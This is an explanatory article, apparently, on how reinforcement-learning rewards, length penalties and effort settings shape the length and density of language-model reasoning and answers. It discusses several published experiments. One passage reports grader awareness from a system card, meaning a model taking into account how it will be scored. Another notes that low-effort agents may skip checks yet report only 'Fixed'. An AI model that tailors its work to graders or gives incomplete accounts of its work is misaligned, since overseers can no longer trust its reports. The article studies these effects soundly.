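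On AIME 2025, the final model used 56% fewer tokens than the original and scored about three points lower, or one problem out of 30. After the first stage alone, the model solved four fewer problems than the original, so training on easy problems had more of a downside than the study's title implies. On GSM-Plus, where the original model's responses were already short, the final model's were slightly longer.

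Bounhar and colleagues also report that average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 61.7% to 68.6%. The rise comes entirely from one set of olympiad problems, where the score went from 4.6% to 47.4%. The original score is suspiciously low, because a weaker model with 3 billion parameters scored 35.3%. The original model averaged nearly 30,000 tokens on these problems and had a limit of about 42,000, so it may often have reached the limit before giving an answer. Average accuracy on the other five benchmarks fell by less than half a percentage point.

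The experiment shows that a model can learn to reason more briefly without an explicit penalty for length, but it does not show how much the easy problems contributed. At the start of training, more than 15% of responses hit the token limit. A response cut off before it reaches an answer receives no reward, so training under the limit favors shorter responses. The second stage used harder problems under the same limit, and responses to the benchmarks still became a little shorter, which suggests that the limit caused some of the shortening. A run with the same limit but without the easy problems would separate the two effects, but the study does not report one.

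The study also offers a more general reason why responses grow longer. Each extra token gives the model more text on which to base its final answer, and on average more information cannot make that answer less predictable. If length is not penalized, the model can therefore become more certain of its answer by writing more before giving it. But a model can also become completely certain of a wrong answer, so this argument alone does not show that longer responses would earn more reward.

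### From small open models to frontier models

The experiments that separate useful length from accidental length used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and nearly all of the training problems were in mathematics. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero, has 671 billion parameters. Dividing by the length of each answer creates the same unequal weights in a model of any size. The effect on length is harder to predict, because it also depends on the mix of problems, the length limit and anything else in the reward.

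Most of these details are secret for the leading commercial models. Raschka notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-5.6, or even its openly available gpt-oss models. The models' token counts alone cannot show whether the training formula had a length bias, since useful reasoning and accidental growth both increase the count.

Developers of several large open models have published more, and they control length deliberately. According to Raschka's survey, DeepSeek V4 learned its reasoning modes through GRPO with a different length penalty for each. Thinking Machines Lab penalized its Inkling model for each token during training and reduced the penalty when the prompt asked for more effort. Moonshot AI set a token budget for each problem when it trained Kimi K3, and on simple checkable tasks it gave any response over the budget a reward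 of −1, lower than the 0 for a wrong answer. Such deliberate penalties could easily outweigh an accidental bias in the formula.

If the leading companies do something similar, the long reasoning of their models at the highest effort settings may be largely a choice about how much to penalize extra tokens during training. Moonshot's experience with an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, suggests a reason to keep the penalty low some of the time. Moonshot reported that a model trained under a fixed token limit can settle into short solutions and lose the ability to benefit from more tokens. It therefore alternated between training with a limit and training without one. In a test on another of its models, this cut token use by 25% to 30% with little change in benchmark scores, so some of the length was unnecessary even in a large model.

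## Why would reasoning training make the visible prose denser?

Training on checkable answers tends to make reasoning longer, but it could also make the wording denser, because a model can take more steps to solve a problem and use fewer words for each one. Two hypotheses connect this kind of training to the dense prose that users complain about. The compression hypothesis is that training rewards a model for fitting the same content into fewer tokens. The leakage hypothesis is that the model develops a shorthand in its hidden reasoning and then uses it in visible answers too.

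Suppose a model investigates why a website stopped working and labels three possible causes H1, H2 and H3 in its reasoning. It then tells the user: "H2 holds: expired login → retry loop → timeout." A plain version would be: "The site stopped working because its database login had expired. The program kept trying the old login until it ran out of time." The arrows save tokens, so compression could explain them. The label "H2" suggests leakage because only someone who has read the reasoning would understand it.

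### Why a checker might favour compressed text

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, the paper with the survey of 14 models, also proposes the compression hypothesis. Clark and colleagues start from research suggesting that people balance what is easy to say against what is easy to understand. Sentence structures that often confuse listeners tend to fall out of use. A pretrained model picks up this balance from human text. Training on human preferences preserves some of it, because a rater who can't follow an answer may vote against it. By contrast, a program that checks answers gives the same reward whether or not a person could follow the text.

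That removes the penalty for confusing wording, but it doesn't by itself favour short text. The second part of the hypothesis is a limit on length. A response cut off at its token limit gets no reward, and in a long coding session the model's earlier text uses up its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Some developers also penalize extra tokens directly. Under any of these limits, a model that uses fewer words per step can fit in more steps.

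Such limits affect real training runs. In *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), the French developer Mistral AI describes raising the maximum response length from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens because a noticeable share of responses were reaching the limit. The models then did better on the hardest problems. But when the limit stays fixed, a model can gain only by writing less or wording it more tightly.

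Clark and colleagues think verifiable rewards are a more likely source of this pressure than human feedback, since training on human feedback usually makes answers longer.

### The length-penalty experiment

To test whether pressure to be brief changes a model's grammar, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to turn descriptions of events into sentences. One description listed the event "mail", the agent "he", the theme "a book" and the recipient "the kids". Both "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are correct, and the first is one token shorter.

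Each sentence earned a reward:

reward = (1 if the sentence is correct and properly formatted, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

Here λ is the penalty per token and is unrelated to the λ in PPO. A program checked that the sentence kept the verb and contained every phrase word for word in the right grammatical role, and it accepted either version. The prompt contained no request for compressed language and no mention of a shorter version.

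A second number, β, set the strength of the KL penalty. The team did 24 runs, three for each combination of four values of λ (0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1) and two of β (0 and 0.04). Each run had 500 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 sentences for each of eight prompts. The team used Dr. GRPO, so the accidental length bias of ordinary GRPO cannot explain the results.

After training, the team tested the model on new sentences that used either the constructions from training or six others that the training had not targeted.

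| Construction | Shorter version | Longer version | Tokens saved | Did the length penalty favour the shorter version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | gave his wife a gift | gave a gift to his wife | 1 | Yes |
| In training | the book the professor wrote | the book that the professor wrote | 1 | Yes |
| In training | knew the answer was wrong | knew that the answer was wrong | 1 | Yes |
| In training, as a control | picked up the book | picked the book up | 0 | Equal length |
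| New, optional "that" | was sure the door was locked | the same, with "that" after "sure" | 1 | Yes |
| New, optional "that" | spoke slowly so we could follow along | the same, with "so that" for "so" | 1 | Yes |
| New, unrelated | noticed the old house's roof | noticed the roof of the old house | 1 | Only without the KL penalty |
| New, unrelated | ate all the cookies | ate all of the cookies | 1 | Little room to change |
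| New, unrelated | left early to catch the train | the same, with "in order to" for "to" | 2 | No |
| New, unrelated | a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | Usually 2 | No |

With neither penalty, the share of shorter versions ranged from 0% to 100% across runs, depending on the random starting conditions. A reward for correctness alone therefore let the style drift but did not favour short wording. The compression hypothesis needs both a checker that ignores readability and some pressure on length.

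Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made every run choose the shorter version almost every time. For both trained constructions with an optional "that", the share was above 98% at every λ above zero. With the KL penalty, the preference grew more gradually as λ rose. The mathematics of the reward explains the difference. If both versions are correct, the best possible model under the combined reward satisfies:

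log odds of the shorter version after training = log odds before training + (λ × tokens saved) / β

Suppose the model starts by using each version half the time, and the shorter one saves one token. With β at 0.04, the formula predicts that the model will choose the shorter version 56% of the time when λ is 0.01, 68% when it is 0.03 and 92% when it is 0.1. With β at zero, nothing keeps the model near its starting point, so the preference grows as long as training continues, and even a one-token saving can lead the model to choose the shorter version almost every time.

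The model extended the habit to new constructions with an optional "that", but of the four unrelated constructions, only the possessive changed. One of the other three was a poor test because the original model already wrote the shorter "all the cookies" almost every time. The remaining two did not change, even though their shorter versions usually saved two tokens. A general rule of saving tokens would have changed more of these constructions, so the model had learned a habit specific to certain ones.

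### What a small model can show

In the experiment, a length penalty changed the model's grammar without any instruction to write differently, and it also affected constructions that the training did not target. The style can therefore arise without anyone intending it, which is the part of the compression hypothesis that most needed evidence.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that compression produced the prose of frontier models. Dropping "that" is only part of one of the six features the team counted in its survey, and the experiment did not test stacked nouns, new verbs made from nouns, or inanimate subjects with verbs for living things. The team also measured how unusual the trained models' word sequences were in answers to 40 unrelated prompts, but its conclusions rest on the pairs of constructions in the table. Most of the shorter versions in the table, such as "He mailed the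 kids a book", are also easy to read.

The model's sensitivity to context changed. People are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which spreads the information more evenly and gives the reader some warning. A model that always omits "that" will also omit it where the reader needs it most. Each omission does little harm, but the harm could add up over a page of technical explanation.

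A larger model with far more training might compress its prose in more settings, or it might learn to use one style for tasks with checked answers and another for conversation. Frontier models also get other rewards, including some for pleasing human readers, that could discourage compression. Clark and colleagues say the best way to find the cause would be to study frontier models during training, which was not feasible for them.

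The model in this experiment wrote no hidden reasoning, so the penalty also applied directly to the visible sentence. In a reasoning model, most of the tokens may be hidden, and much of the incentive to use fewer tokens would then apply to the hidden text. Some other mechanism would have to transfer the compressed style from the reasoning to the answer.

### Shorthand from the hidden reasoning

Leakage could provide that step in two ways. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes shorthand more likely in one may make it more likely in the other. The reasoning is also in the model's context when it writes the answer, and language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text. Turning reasoning off removes only the second route, so answers should become plainer if that route matters, but some of the density should remain if the first matters too.

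Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for programmers, describes behavior consistent with this explanation. It warns that after many tool calls the model can write chains of arrows, overly technical phrases and "references to thinking the user never saw". It suggests instructions that allow terse shorthand between tool calls but tell the model to keep stacks of hyphenated words and labels it made up earlier out of the final summary.

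The references to unseen thinking are the guide's best evidence for leakage, because a preference for fewer tokens would not produce them on its own. The guide gives no figures for how often they occur. It also groups together all the text written during the work, so the shorthand could come from the hidden reasoning or from the notes between tool calls.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Mythos 5's hidden reasoning was "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. If the style of the reasoning leaks into the answers, we would expect both to be dense, but the same pattern would appear if training had compressed each separately.

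Sometimes the reasoning itself appears in the visible reply. In the survey by Clark and colleagues, this happened in three of Kimi K2.5's 70 essays, and the team had to remove the reasoning. This is a failure to mark where the reasoning ends, so it is weak evidence about style, but it shows that the reasoning and the reply are not always separated.

### Ministral 3 and the spread of monologue

In Mistral's Ministral 3, a reasoning style spread into chat answers. Mistral wanted the Instruct versions, general-purpose assistants without a separate reasoning stage, to work through problems at greater length. It added long reasoning examples, with special system prompts, to the supervised fine-tuning data in varying proportions. As the proportion rose, the model scored higher on science and maths tests, but its answers also began to include internal monologue, backtracking and too much reflection,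 which Mistral considered unnatural for a chat assistant.

In one sample, the model was asked for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. It began "Okay, let's try to solve this problem step by step" and reached a result. It then wrote "Wait, but let's check another way" and eventually gave the correct answer, 70.

This is good evidence that training on reasoning text can make a model more capable while worsening the style in which it talks to users. It is less direct evidence of leakage in models like Fable 5, because Ministral 3 Instruct's output has no hidden part, so the training examples taught it to produce this kind of text where users would see it. The model also rambled, which is the opposite of Claudish's abbreviated style.

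Leakage can carry any style from the reasoning into the visible prose, so it explains denser prose only if the reasoning is already dense. It should make a model's prose chatty if the reasoning is full of "wait" and second thoughts, and fill it with shorthand if the reasoning is full of arrows and labels. Something else, perhaps compression, has to make the reasoning dense first.

Developers can also train the visible answer separately. For the reasoning versions of Ministral 3, Mistral ended with a round of preference training and removed the reasoning before a reward model scored the answers. Before this round, the models were weaker in conversation than their problem-solving ability would suggest. The training substantially improved the two larger models on chat benchmarks, but the smallest improved little on public tests. Reasoning training therefore need not determine how the final answer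 reads if later rewards favour readable text.

### Writing for other models

The later rewards may also favour density, because another model often grades the responses. In part of Ministral 3's reinforcement learning, a language model checked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was the fraction of criteria the response met. Mistral found that this stage improved general chat. But such a reward could encourage dense writing, because an answer that packs in more points can meet more criteria, and the grading model may follow dense text more easily than a person would. Mistral did not test for this effect.

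Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, has given a similar explanation. According to *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Kernion said that models after Opus 4.6 were optimized more for maths and code. They were also trained heavily to write technical explanations for other AI models, which Kernion considers the main cause of Claudish. Language models can hold much more in working memory than people and pick up subtler cues, so a style that suits them can overload a human reader.

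Kernion's account and the compression hypothesis both attribute the denser prose to rewards for technical work that make it less suited to human readers, but the mechanisms differ. In Kernion's account, if the intended reader is another model, dense text can earn a higher reward even when tokens are unlimited, because that reader can easily understand it. Kernion knows things about Claude's training that outsiders don't, so this is the most direct testimony about the cause. It is still one engineer's explanation, without published data to check it against.

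Kernion also said that the more maths and code a model trains on, the more its developer has to reward explanations that people can easily follow. He said Anthropic struck a better balance in Opus 5.5. Clark's team and Graphite, whose figures Franzen reported, both measured a change in that direction between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. This fits the idea that rewards caused the denser prose, but Anthropic may have changed other parts of the training at the same time. Kernion did not claim that Opus 5.5 writes better than Opus 4.6.

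The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that grader awareness, meaning signs that the model is taking into account how its work will be scored, increased during training. When researchers suppressed this awareness by altering the model's internal activity, the model communicated differently in coding tasks. So grader awareness does affect how the model communicates, but it would help explain dense prose only if suppressing it made the prose plainer. Grader awareness was also lower in ordinary use than in training, which should weaken any effect on real users unless training had already ingrained the habit.

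### Private labels and deliberate style

Some shorthand could arise without any special training. During a long task, a model needs names for the files, faults and ideas it keeps returning to, just as colleagues on a project develop their own jargon. These names become a problem when the model uses them with someone who hasn't seen where they came from. Anthropic's guide addresses this directly and instructs the model to leave behind the vocabulary it built up while working.

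This explanation fits the finding that several features of dense prose were less pronounced in single essays than in chats and coding sessions. It cannot explain all of the density, because the model-written essays still had more rare word pairs than the students' essays, and a model writing an essay from one prompt has little chance to build up labels.

The blogger cmart instead suspects that Claude's voice is at least partly a deliberate choice by Anthropic, because OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 4 write more normally. The comparison shows that a capable model does not have to write this way, but two companies could get different styles without choosing them if they trained on different mixes of maths, code and conversation. Anthropic also publishes instructions for suppressing the shorthand, and Kernion describes the writing as a hard problem that the company is still working on. A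 deliberate choice is more plausible for the short, punchy sentences that cmart also complains about than for the arrows and unexplained labels.

Some models may also have picked up the dense style by imitation. cmart believes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 sounds like Claude because its training drew on Claude's output. If other developers did the same, the style could have arisen in one model and spread to the others, so finding it in several companies' models would be weaker evidence that they all faced the same training pressure.

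### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that the existing studies have not tested directly.

| Explanation | Prediction | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Tighter limits on tokens produce denser prose | Train copies of one reasoning model under different limits and compare their answers |
| Leakage | A change in the style of the reasoning also appears in the answer | Penalize length only in the hidden reasoning, then examine the visible answers |
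| Writing for other models | Other models understand the dense version as well as a plain one, but people do not | Give both versions to models and people and ask questions about the content |
| Private labels | A fresh session, without the earlier conversation, describes the same work more plainly | Compare summaries by the original session and a new one |
| Deliberate style | The density matches the developer's style guidelines or example answers | Examine the developer's training records |

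Outsiders could test the explanations based on private labels and writing for other models on today's commercial models, because those tests need only the finished text. Testing compression and leakage requires control over training, but researchers could start with a small open model such as Olmo. It would be especially informative to penalize length only in the hidden reasoning. If the reasoning became denser but the answers stayed plain, leakage would be an unlikely explanation, at least for that model. If the answers became denser too, leakage would be the likely cause, because the penalty did not apply to them.

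## What does a higher reasoning setting do to the length of the answer?

Many developers now train a single model to reason at several lengths and let the customer choose one with an effort setting. A higher setting mainly produces more hidden reasoning. The visible answer often stays about the same length, but it can grow when the model works with tools or when the customer switches reasoning off.

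### How a model learns effort levels

An effort level can reach the model as ordinary text. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the system prompt contains a line such as "Reasoning effort: high". Raschka thinks the effort menu in ChatGPT probably adds a similar line. Developers include these labels in training because the words would not have the same effect on a model that had never learned what they mean.

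Developers can teach a model the labels through supervised fine-tuning, pairing each label with example responses that contain the right amount of reasoning. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra's "medium-effort" mode, which uses less compute, partly on examples that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generated at its own medium setting, so Nemotron's medium effort is partly modeled on OpenAI's.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning with a penalty per token that depends on the label:

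reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ(e) × number of tokens

Here e is the requested effort and λ(e) is the penalty for each token, which is large at low effort and small at high effort. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling on this principle but has not published the exact formula. Inkling's effort levels are numbers from 0 to 1, so a prompt might contain "Thinking effort level: 0.8".

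Suppose a model can solve a certain kind of problem in two ways. The figures are invented.

| Approach | Tokens | Chance of a correct answer | Average reward at low effort (λ = 0.0001) | Average reward at high effort (λ = 0.00001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 500 | 70% | 0.65 | 0.695 |
| Long reasoning | 5,000 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Training favours the short approach when the prompt has the low-effort label and the long approach when it has the high-effort label, because 20 points of accuracy justify 4,500 tokens only at high effort. The model learns both approaches, and the label determines which one it uses.

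A penalty on every token also applies to the visible answer, but the answer has far fewer tokens to cut. At the low-effort rate, removing 1,000 tokens of reasoning raises the reward by 0.1 points, while removing 20 tokens from the answer raises it by 0.002. This is one reason to expect effort settings to change the length of the reasoning far more than the length of the answer.

Moonshot AI used token budgets to train Kimi K3, starting with a large budget for a max-effort version, then lowering it for high-effort and low-effort versions. It did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, then combined the nine resulting specialist models into one through distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the output of others. DeepSeek V4 also began as separate specialists, each with its own length penalty and context window. Its highest mode adds an instruction that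 begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted". The same instruction would not have the same effect on another company's model.

An effort level influences when the model stops reasoning, whereas with a hard budget, outside software ends the reasoning at a chosen number of tokens and the model has to answer from whatever it has written so far. NVIDIA trained Nemotron for this by cutting example reasoning at random points and keeping the original final answers. Alibaba's Qwen3 could continue from interrupted reasoning without such training.

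Raschka suspects that OpenAI combined example responses with length-dependent rewards for gpt-oss, but this is a guess because the method is unpublished.

### The settings that developers offer

Anthropic has one setting for the whole response. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the setting affects visible text, tool calls and thinking, and works even when thinking is off. The company describes it as a signal to the model, not a strict token budget.

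OpenAI has separate settings for reasoning effort, which guides how much the model thinks, and verbosity, which influences how detailed the visible answer is. For GPT-5 models, verbosity can be low, medium or high, with medium as the default, according to OpenAI's help page on response length. A customer can therefore ask for a lot of reasoning and a brief answer in the same request.

Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* introduced the thinking level, a setting that controls the maximum depth of reasoning. The levels are relative guidelines rather than guaranteed numbers of tokens. Earlier Gemini models used a numerical thinking budget, which customers could set between 128 and 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Google Cloud calls the budget a soft limit.

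The levels and defaults in the table come from the developers' documentation. The Google rows come from *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the OpenAI rows come from *Using GPT-6*.

| Model | Available levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
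| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | four, from minimal to high | minimal |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | low, medium, high | high |

The same effort label can mean different amounts of reasoning, even within one company. Anthropic warns that a given level does not produce the same amount of thinking on Sonnet 5.5 as on Sonnet 5, and it advises customers to test the levels again when they change models. The default level can also change between models. Claude Opus 5 ran at high effort by default, while Opus 5.5 runs at medium, so comparing the two at their defaults changes both the model and the effort setting.

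An effort level also does not fix how much the model thinks about a given question. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude decides for each request whether to think. At low effort it skips thinking on simple tasks, and at max it can think without limit, but no level guarantees that it will think at all. A request for the capital of Australia might use about the same number of tokens at several levels, while a difficult proof could use many times more at the highest level than at lower ones.

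OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, which does more work on each request and is independent of the effort level. Two requests at medium effort can therefore have very different token totals if only one uses pro mode.

### A token ledger for one question

Nous Research used this maths problem in its study of token efficiency. The number of apples on six trees increases by the same amount from each tree to the next. The fullest tree has twice as many apples as the emptiest, and there are 990 apples in total. How many apples are on the fullest tree?

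The answer is 220. A short explanation might be that the trees carry 5d, 6d, 7d, 8d, 9d and 10d apples, where d is the step from one tree to the next, so 45d is 990 and d is 22. The figures below are illustrative, not measured, and show what could happen at two effort levels.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 300 | 3,000 |
| Tool-call tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Visible-answer tokens | 60 | 65 |
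| Total output tokens | 360 | 3,065 |
| Visible share of the total | 17% | 2% |
| Words the user reads | About 45 | About 49 |
| Cost at $50 per million output tokens | 1.8 cents | 15.3 cents |
| Wait before the answer at 100 tokens a second | 3 seconds | 30 seconds |

The total rises about 8.5 times, but the answer is only four words longer. The extra reasoning might include a second method, a check of the result and a few abandoned ideas, which need not appear in the explanation. The user mainly notices a longer wait, and the customer gets a larger bill. The table uses the price Anthropic charged for Fable 5.1.

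Amounts of reasoning like these are realistic for this problem. Nous Research found that DeepSeek R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens on it and gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. This compares two different models, not two effort settings, but it shows how much the reasoning behind one short answer can vary.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all count reasoning towards a response's token limit, so higher effort can also use up the limit before the answer begins. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the low-effort response in this example would fit, but the high-effort one would cost five cents and contain no answer. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying its reasoning models.

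Anyone making such a ledger from real usage records has to check whether each provider counts thinking tokens as output. In a sample record from Anthropic, the output total of 348 tokens includes 312 thinking tokens, leaving 36 for everything else. Google's sample record for a logic puzzle about three houses lists 171 output tokens and 297 thinking tokens separately. Comparing the two output figures directly would make the Claude response look about twice as long as the Gemini response, although it had only about a fifth as many tokens outside the thinking.

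### Does the visible answer really stay the same?

Anthropic's guidance for two of its recent models supports the pattern in the ledger. Anthropic says that for Fable 5.2, "effort barely changes how long the model's replies are". For Opus 5, it says that effort controls how much the model thinks and does not reliably shorten responses. It tells customers of both models to ask for a different length in the prompt.

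Anthropic's general statement that effort affects all tokens, including visible text, describes what the setting can influence across many models and tasks. The guidance for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 describes how strongly it influences those models' replies, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic gives no word counts, so "barely" could mean a difference of 1% or 10%.

The YapBench results agree with Anthropic's description, since switching reasoning on or off barely changed the length of most models' visible answers. But the results only compare reasoning with no reasoning, not different effort levels, and only cover questions with short answers. On an open-ended request, such as a plan for moving house, more reasoning could lead the model to find and include extra considerations.

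OpenAI's separate verbosity setting suggests that the company, too, thinks effort does not adequately control the length of the answer. Its guide to GPT-6 also deals with style through the prompt. It says GPT-6 Astra tends towards detailed, formatted responses and offers sample instructions for plainer paragraphs. A customer who dislikes the lists and tables is more likely to get rid of them by changing the prompt than by lowering the effort.

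### How much the total grows

In Artificial Analysis's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 used eleven times as many total output tokens at max effort as at low effort, and it scored eight points higher on the Intelligence Index.

The last step, from xhigh to max, was especially expensive. It raised Fable 5.1's score by one point, from 65 to 66, and its cost per task by 38%, from $2.72 to $3.76. Anthropic similarly says that Fable 5.2 achieves most of its gain in capability at high effort, and that max often adds only a little more.

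A higher setting may increase tool calls as well as reasoning, and the totals include both, so the elevenfold increase does not mean that the visible answers became eleven times longer.

Effort labels are also poor guides to token use across companies. GPT-5.6 Sol used slightly fewer tokens at medium effort than Fable 5.1 did at low. The Nous Research study provides a broader comparison because it used high effort throughout. Nous Research asked each model five simple factual questions, six maths problems and a set of logic puzzles. It asked every question five times and limited each response to 30,000 tokens.

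Reasoning models used hundreds of tokens on average even on questions with one-word answers, such as the number of days in February in a leap year. On these questions, most open models used about four times as many tokens as the closed models that used the fewest, and Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many. But on maths and logic, open models typically used less than twice as many tokens as closed ones.

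Most models solved the maths problems, so tokens per question are close to tokens per solved question there. The logic results are harder to interpret because many models failed on altered versions of familiar puzzles, and a low token count doesn't show efficiency when the answer is wrong.

The puzzles also show how much length depends on the question at the same setting. In one, four people with a single torch have to cross a bridge at night as quickly as possible. Models used relatively few tokens on the well-known version, which they had probably seen in training. They used the most on a version with no solution, because they tried many approaches before giving up. By contrast, changing the numbers in two maths problems hardly altered the token count, which suggests the models were working through the maths rather than recalling an answer.

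gpt-oss-120b saved tokens in several ways. Its reasoning used abbreviated language and very little formatting, and it checked its results fewer times. A shorter total can therefore come from doing less work, from writing each step more tightly, or from both. This matters for cost as well, since Nous Research found that some open models were more expensive per question than closed ones even though each token was cheaper.

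The figures date from 2025, and the team was not sure how the service it used interpreted the effort setting for gpt-oss. The figures are still good evidence that "high" does not correspond to a fixed amount of reasoning.

### Effort and concise instructions under a deadline

If a lower setting produces less reasoning, the model may be reaching good answers in fewer tokens, or it may just be stopping sooner. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) tested these two explanations with OpenAI's two gpt-oss models on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

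The team ran each question at different effort levels. It then cut off the high-effort reasoning at the number of tokens the model had used at low or medium effort, and had the model choose an answer from this unfinished reasoning. In all eight comparisons, the completed lower-effort reasoning led to the correct answer more often than the cut-off reasoning, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points.

This comparison is partly between finished and unfinished runs. To separate the two explanations, Carlon and colleagues also stopped every run still going at 512 tokens. Lower effort led by 2.8 to 19 points, and most of the lead came from questions where the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. Where both were still reasoning, the differences were small, went in both directions and could have been due to chance.

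Lower effort therefore helped mainly because the model stopped reasoning and answered sooner. There was little evidence that each token of its reasoning was better. High effort could be more accurate when the model had time to finish, so the better setting depends on how long the user can wait.

However, when a lower-effort run finished early with a wrong choice, the model often gave that choice a probability close to 1. The correct option had a probability below one in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of all completed lower-effort runs, compared with at most 12% of high-effort runs cut off at the same length.

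The same study tested whether instructions in the prompt can replace a trained setting. For Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the team added a request for concise reasoning and stated a token limit, which ranged from 512 to 16,384. This made typical reasoning 12% to 17% shorter, but the size of the limit made little difference. On the science questions, the median length was about 3,740 tokens with the 512-token limit and 3,925 with the 16,384-token limit.

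Another instruction worked better on MMLU-Pro. It gave no number but asked the model to reason concisely and produce a usable answer early. Median reasoning fell from 1,083 to 679 tokens, and the model finished 31.9% of questions correctly within 512 tokens, up from 18.2%. Counting answers the team forced from unfinished runs, accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. With a deadline of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by only one point, which may have been chance.

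Qwen3-14B apparently treated the instruction as a general request for brevity and did not adjust its reasoning to a specific number. Kimi K3, by contrast, learned its effort levels through training with token budgets. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.2 to answer "directly without deliberating" did not stop it from thinking at medium effort and above, and recommends changing the effort level instead.

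All these lengths refer to the reasoning, and the main tests were multiple choice, where the visible answer can be a single letter. The experiments show how effort changes when a model answers, but they do not measure how it changes a written explanation.

### When the visible answer changes too

The clearest exceptions occur when the model acts as an agent. Anthropic says that at lower effort, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls, start work without an introduction and finish with a terse confirmation. At higher effort, it may explain its plan first, write a detailed summary of its changes and add more comments to the code.

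An agent's report can get longer at higher effort for two reasons. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a broken login page. At low effort, it changes one line and reports that the page works. At high effort, it also tests the password reset, finds a second fault and fixes it, so it has more to report. But it may also describe each action at greater length, which would make the report longer even if the work were the same. Comparing words per change would help separate the two effects.

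Extra length of the first kind is not verbosity, since the user needs to know about the second repair. Similarly, a short report at low effort may be short because the model did less. Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts, low effort makes Haiku 5.5 more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. A user who sees only "Fixed" cannot tell whether the model tested the repair.

Low effort can shorten ordinary explanations as well. According to Raschka, Alibaba trained Qwen3's non-reasoning mode on examples with an empty reasoning section followed by a short answer. A model trained this way could learn to answer more briefly when it reasons less, even where a reader would benefit from more explanation. Anthropic reports a related effect for Opus 4.7, which at lower effort levels does only what the user asked for.

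Switching reasoning off can make the visible answer longer. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, Google Cloud warns that reasoning-style text may still appear in the output when the thinking budget is zero. Qwen3's method of switching reasoning off suggests how this can happen. The software inserts an empty reasoning section, so the model goes straight to its answer. If the problem still needs working through, the model can only do that in the text the user sees.

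Switching reasoning off to get a shorter answer could produce a longer one. In the apple-tree example, a model with reasoning off might write 250 tokens of visible working and no hidden reasoning. That total is lower than the 360 tokens at low effort, but the user would have about four times as much to read.

Many of the newest models do not let customers switch reasoning off. It is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests for no reasoning. Customers can still switch it off on some smaller models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5.

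Reasoning and verbosity settings could also interfere with each other. In *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that with reasoning off, GPT-5.1 seemed to ignore the low verbosity setting and behave as if verbosity were set to medium.

Another user disagreed and said that the verbosity instruction reached the model consistently at every effort level. According to that reply, the system converts the settings into numbers in a hidden prompt. On a scale from 1 to 10, low verbosity is 1, medium is 2 and high is 5. If this is correct, low and medium are so close that their answers might look alike even when both settings work. The reply also quoted a standing instruction to be concise, which could narrow the difference further.

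The thread is weak evidence of a fault because neither user gave word counts and OpenAI does not confirm the hidden numbers mentioned there. A programmer could check by sending the same 50 questions at every combination of the reasoning and verbosity settings and counting the words in the visible answers. If the settings are independent, moving from medium to low verbosity should shorten the answers by a similar proportion whether reasoning is off or on.

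## Are longer answers more accurate?

In raw data, longer answers are often less accurate than shorter ones. In *MolecularIQ* (2026), a test of reasoning about chemical structures, failed responses from the ten best models were substantially longer than successful ones. This does not mean that the extra length caused the failures, because hard questions draw longer answers and models also get more of them wrong.

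### Hard questions draw long answers

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, regardless of answer length, but it writes long answers to 20 of the easy questions and 80 of the hard ones.

| Questions | Short answers that are right | Long answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
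| Hard | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
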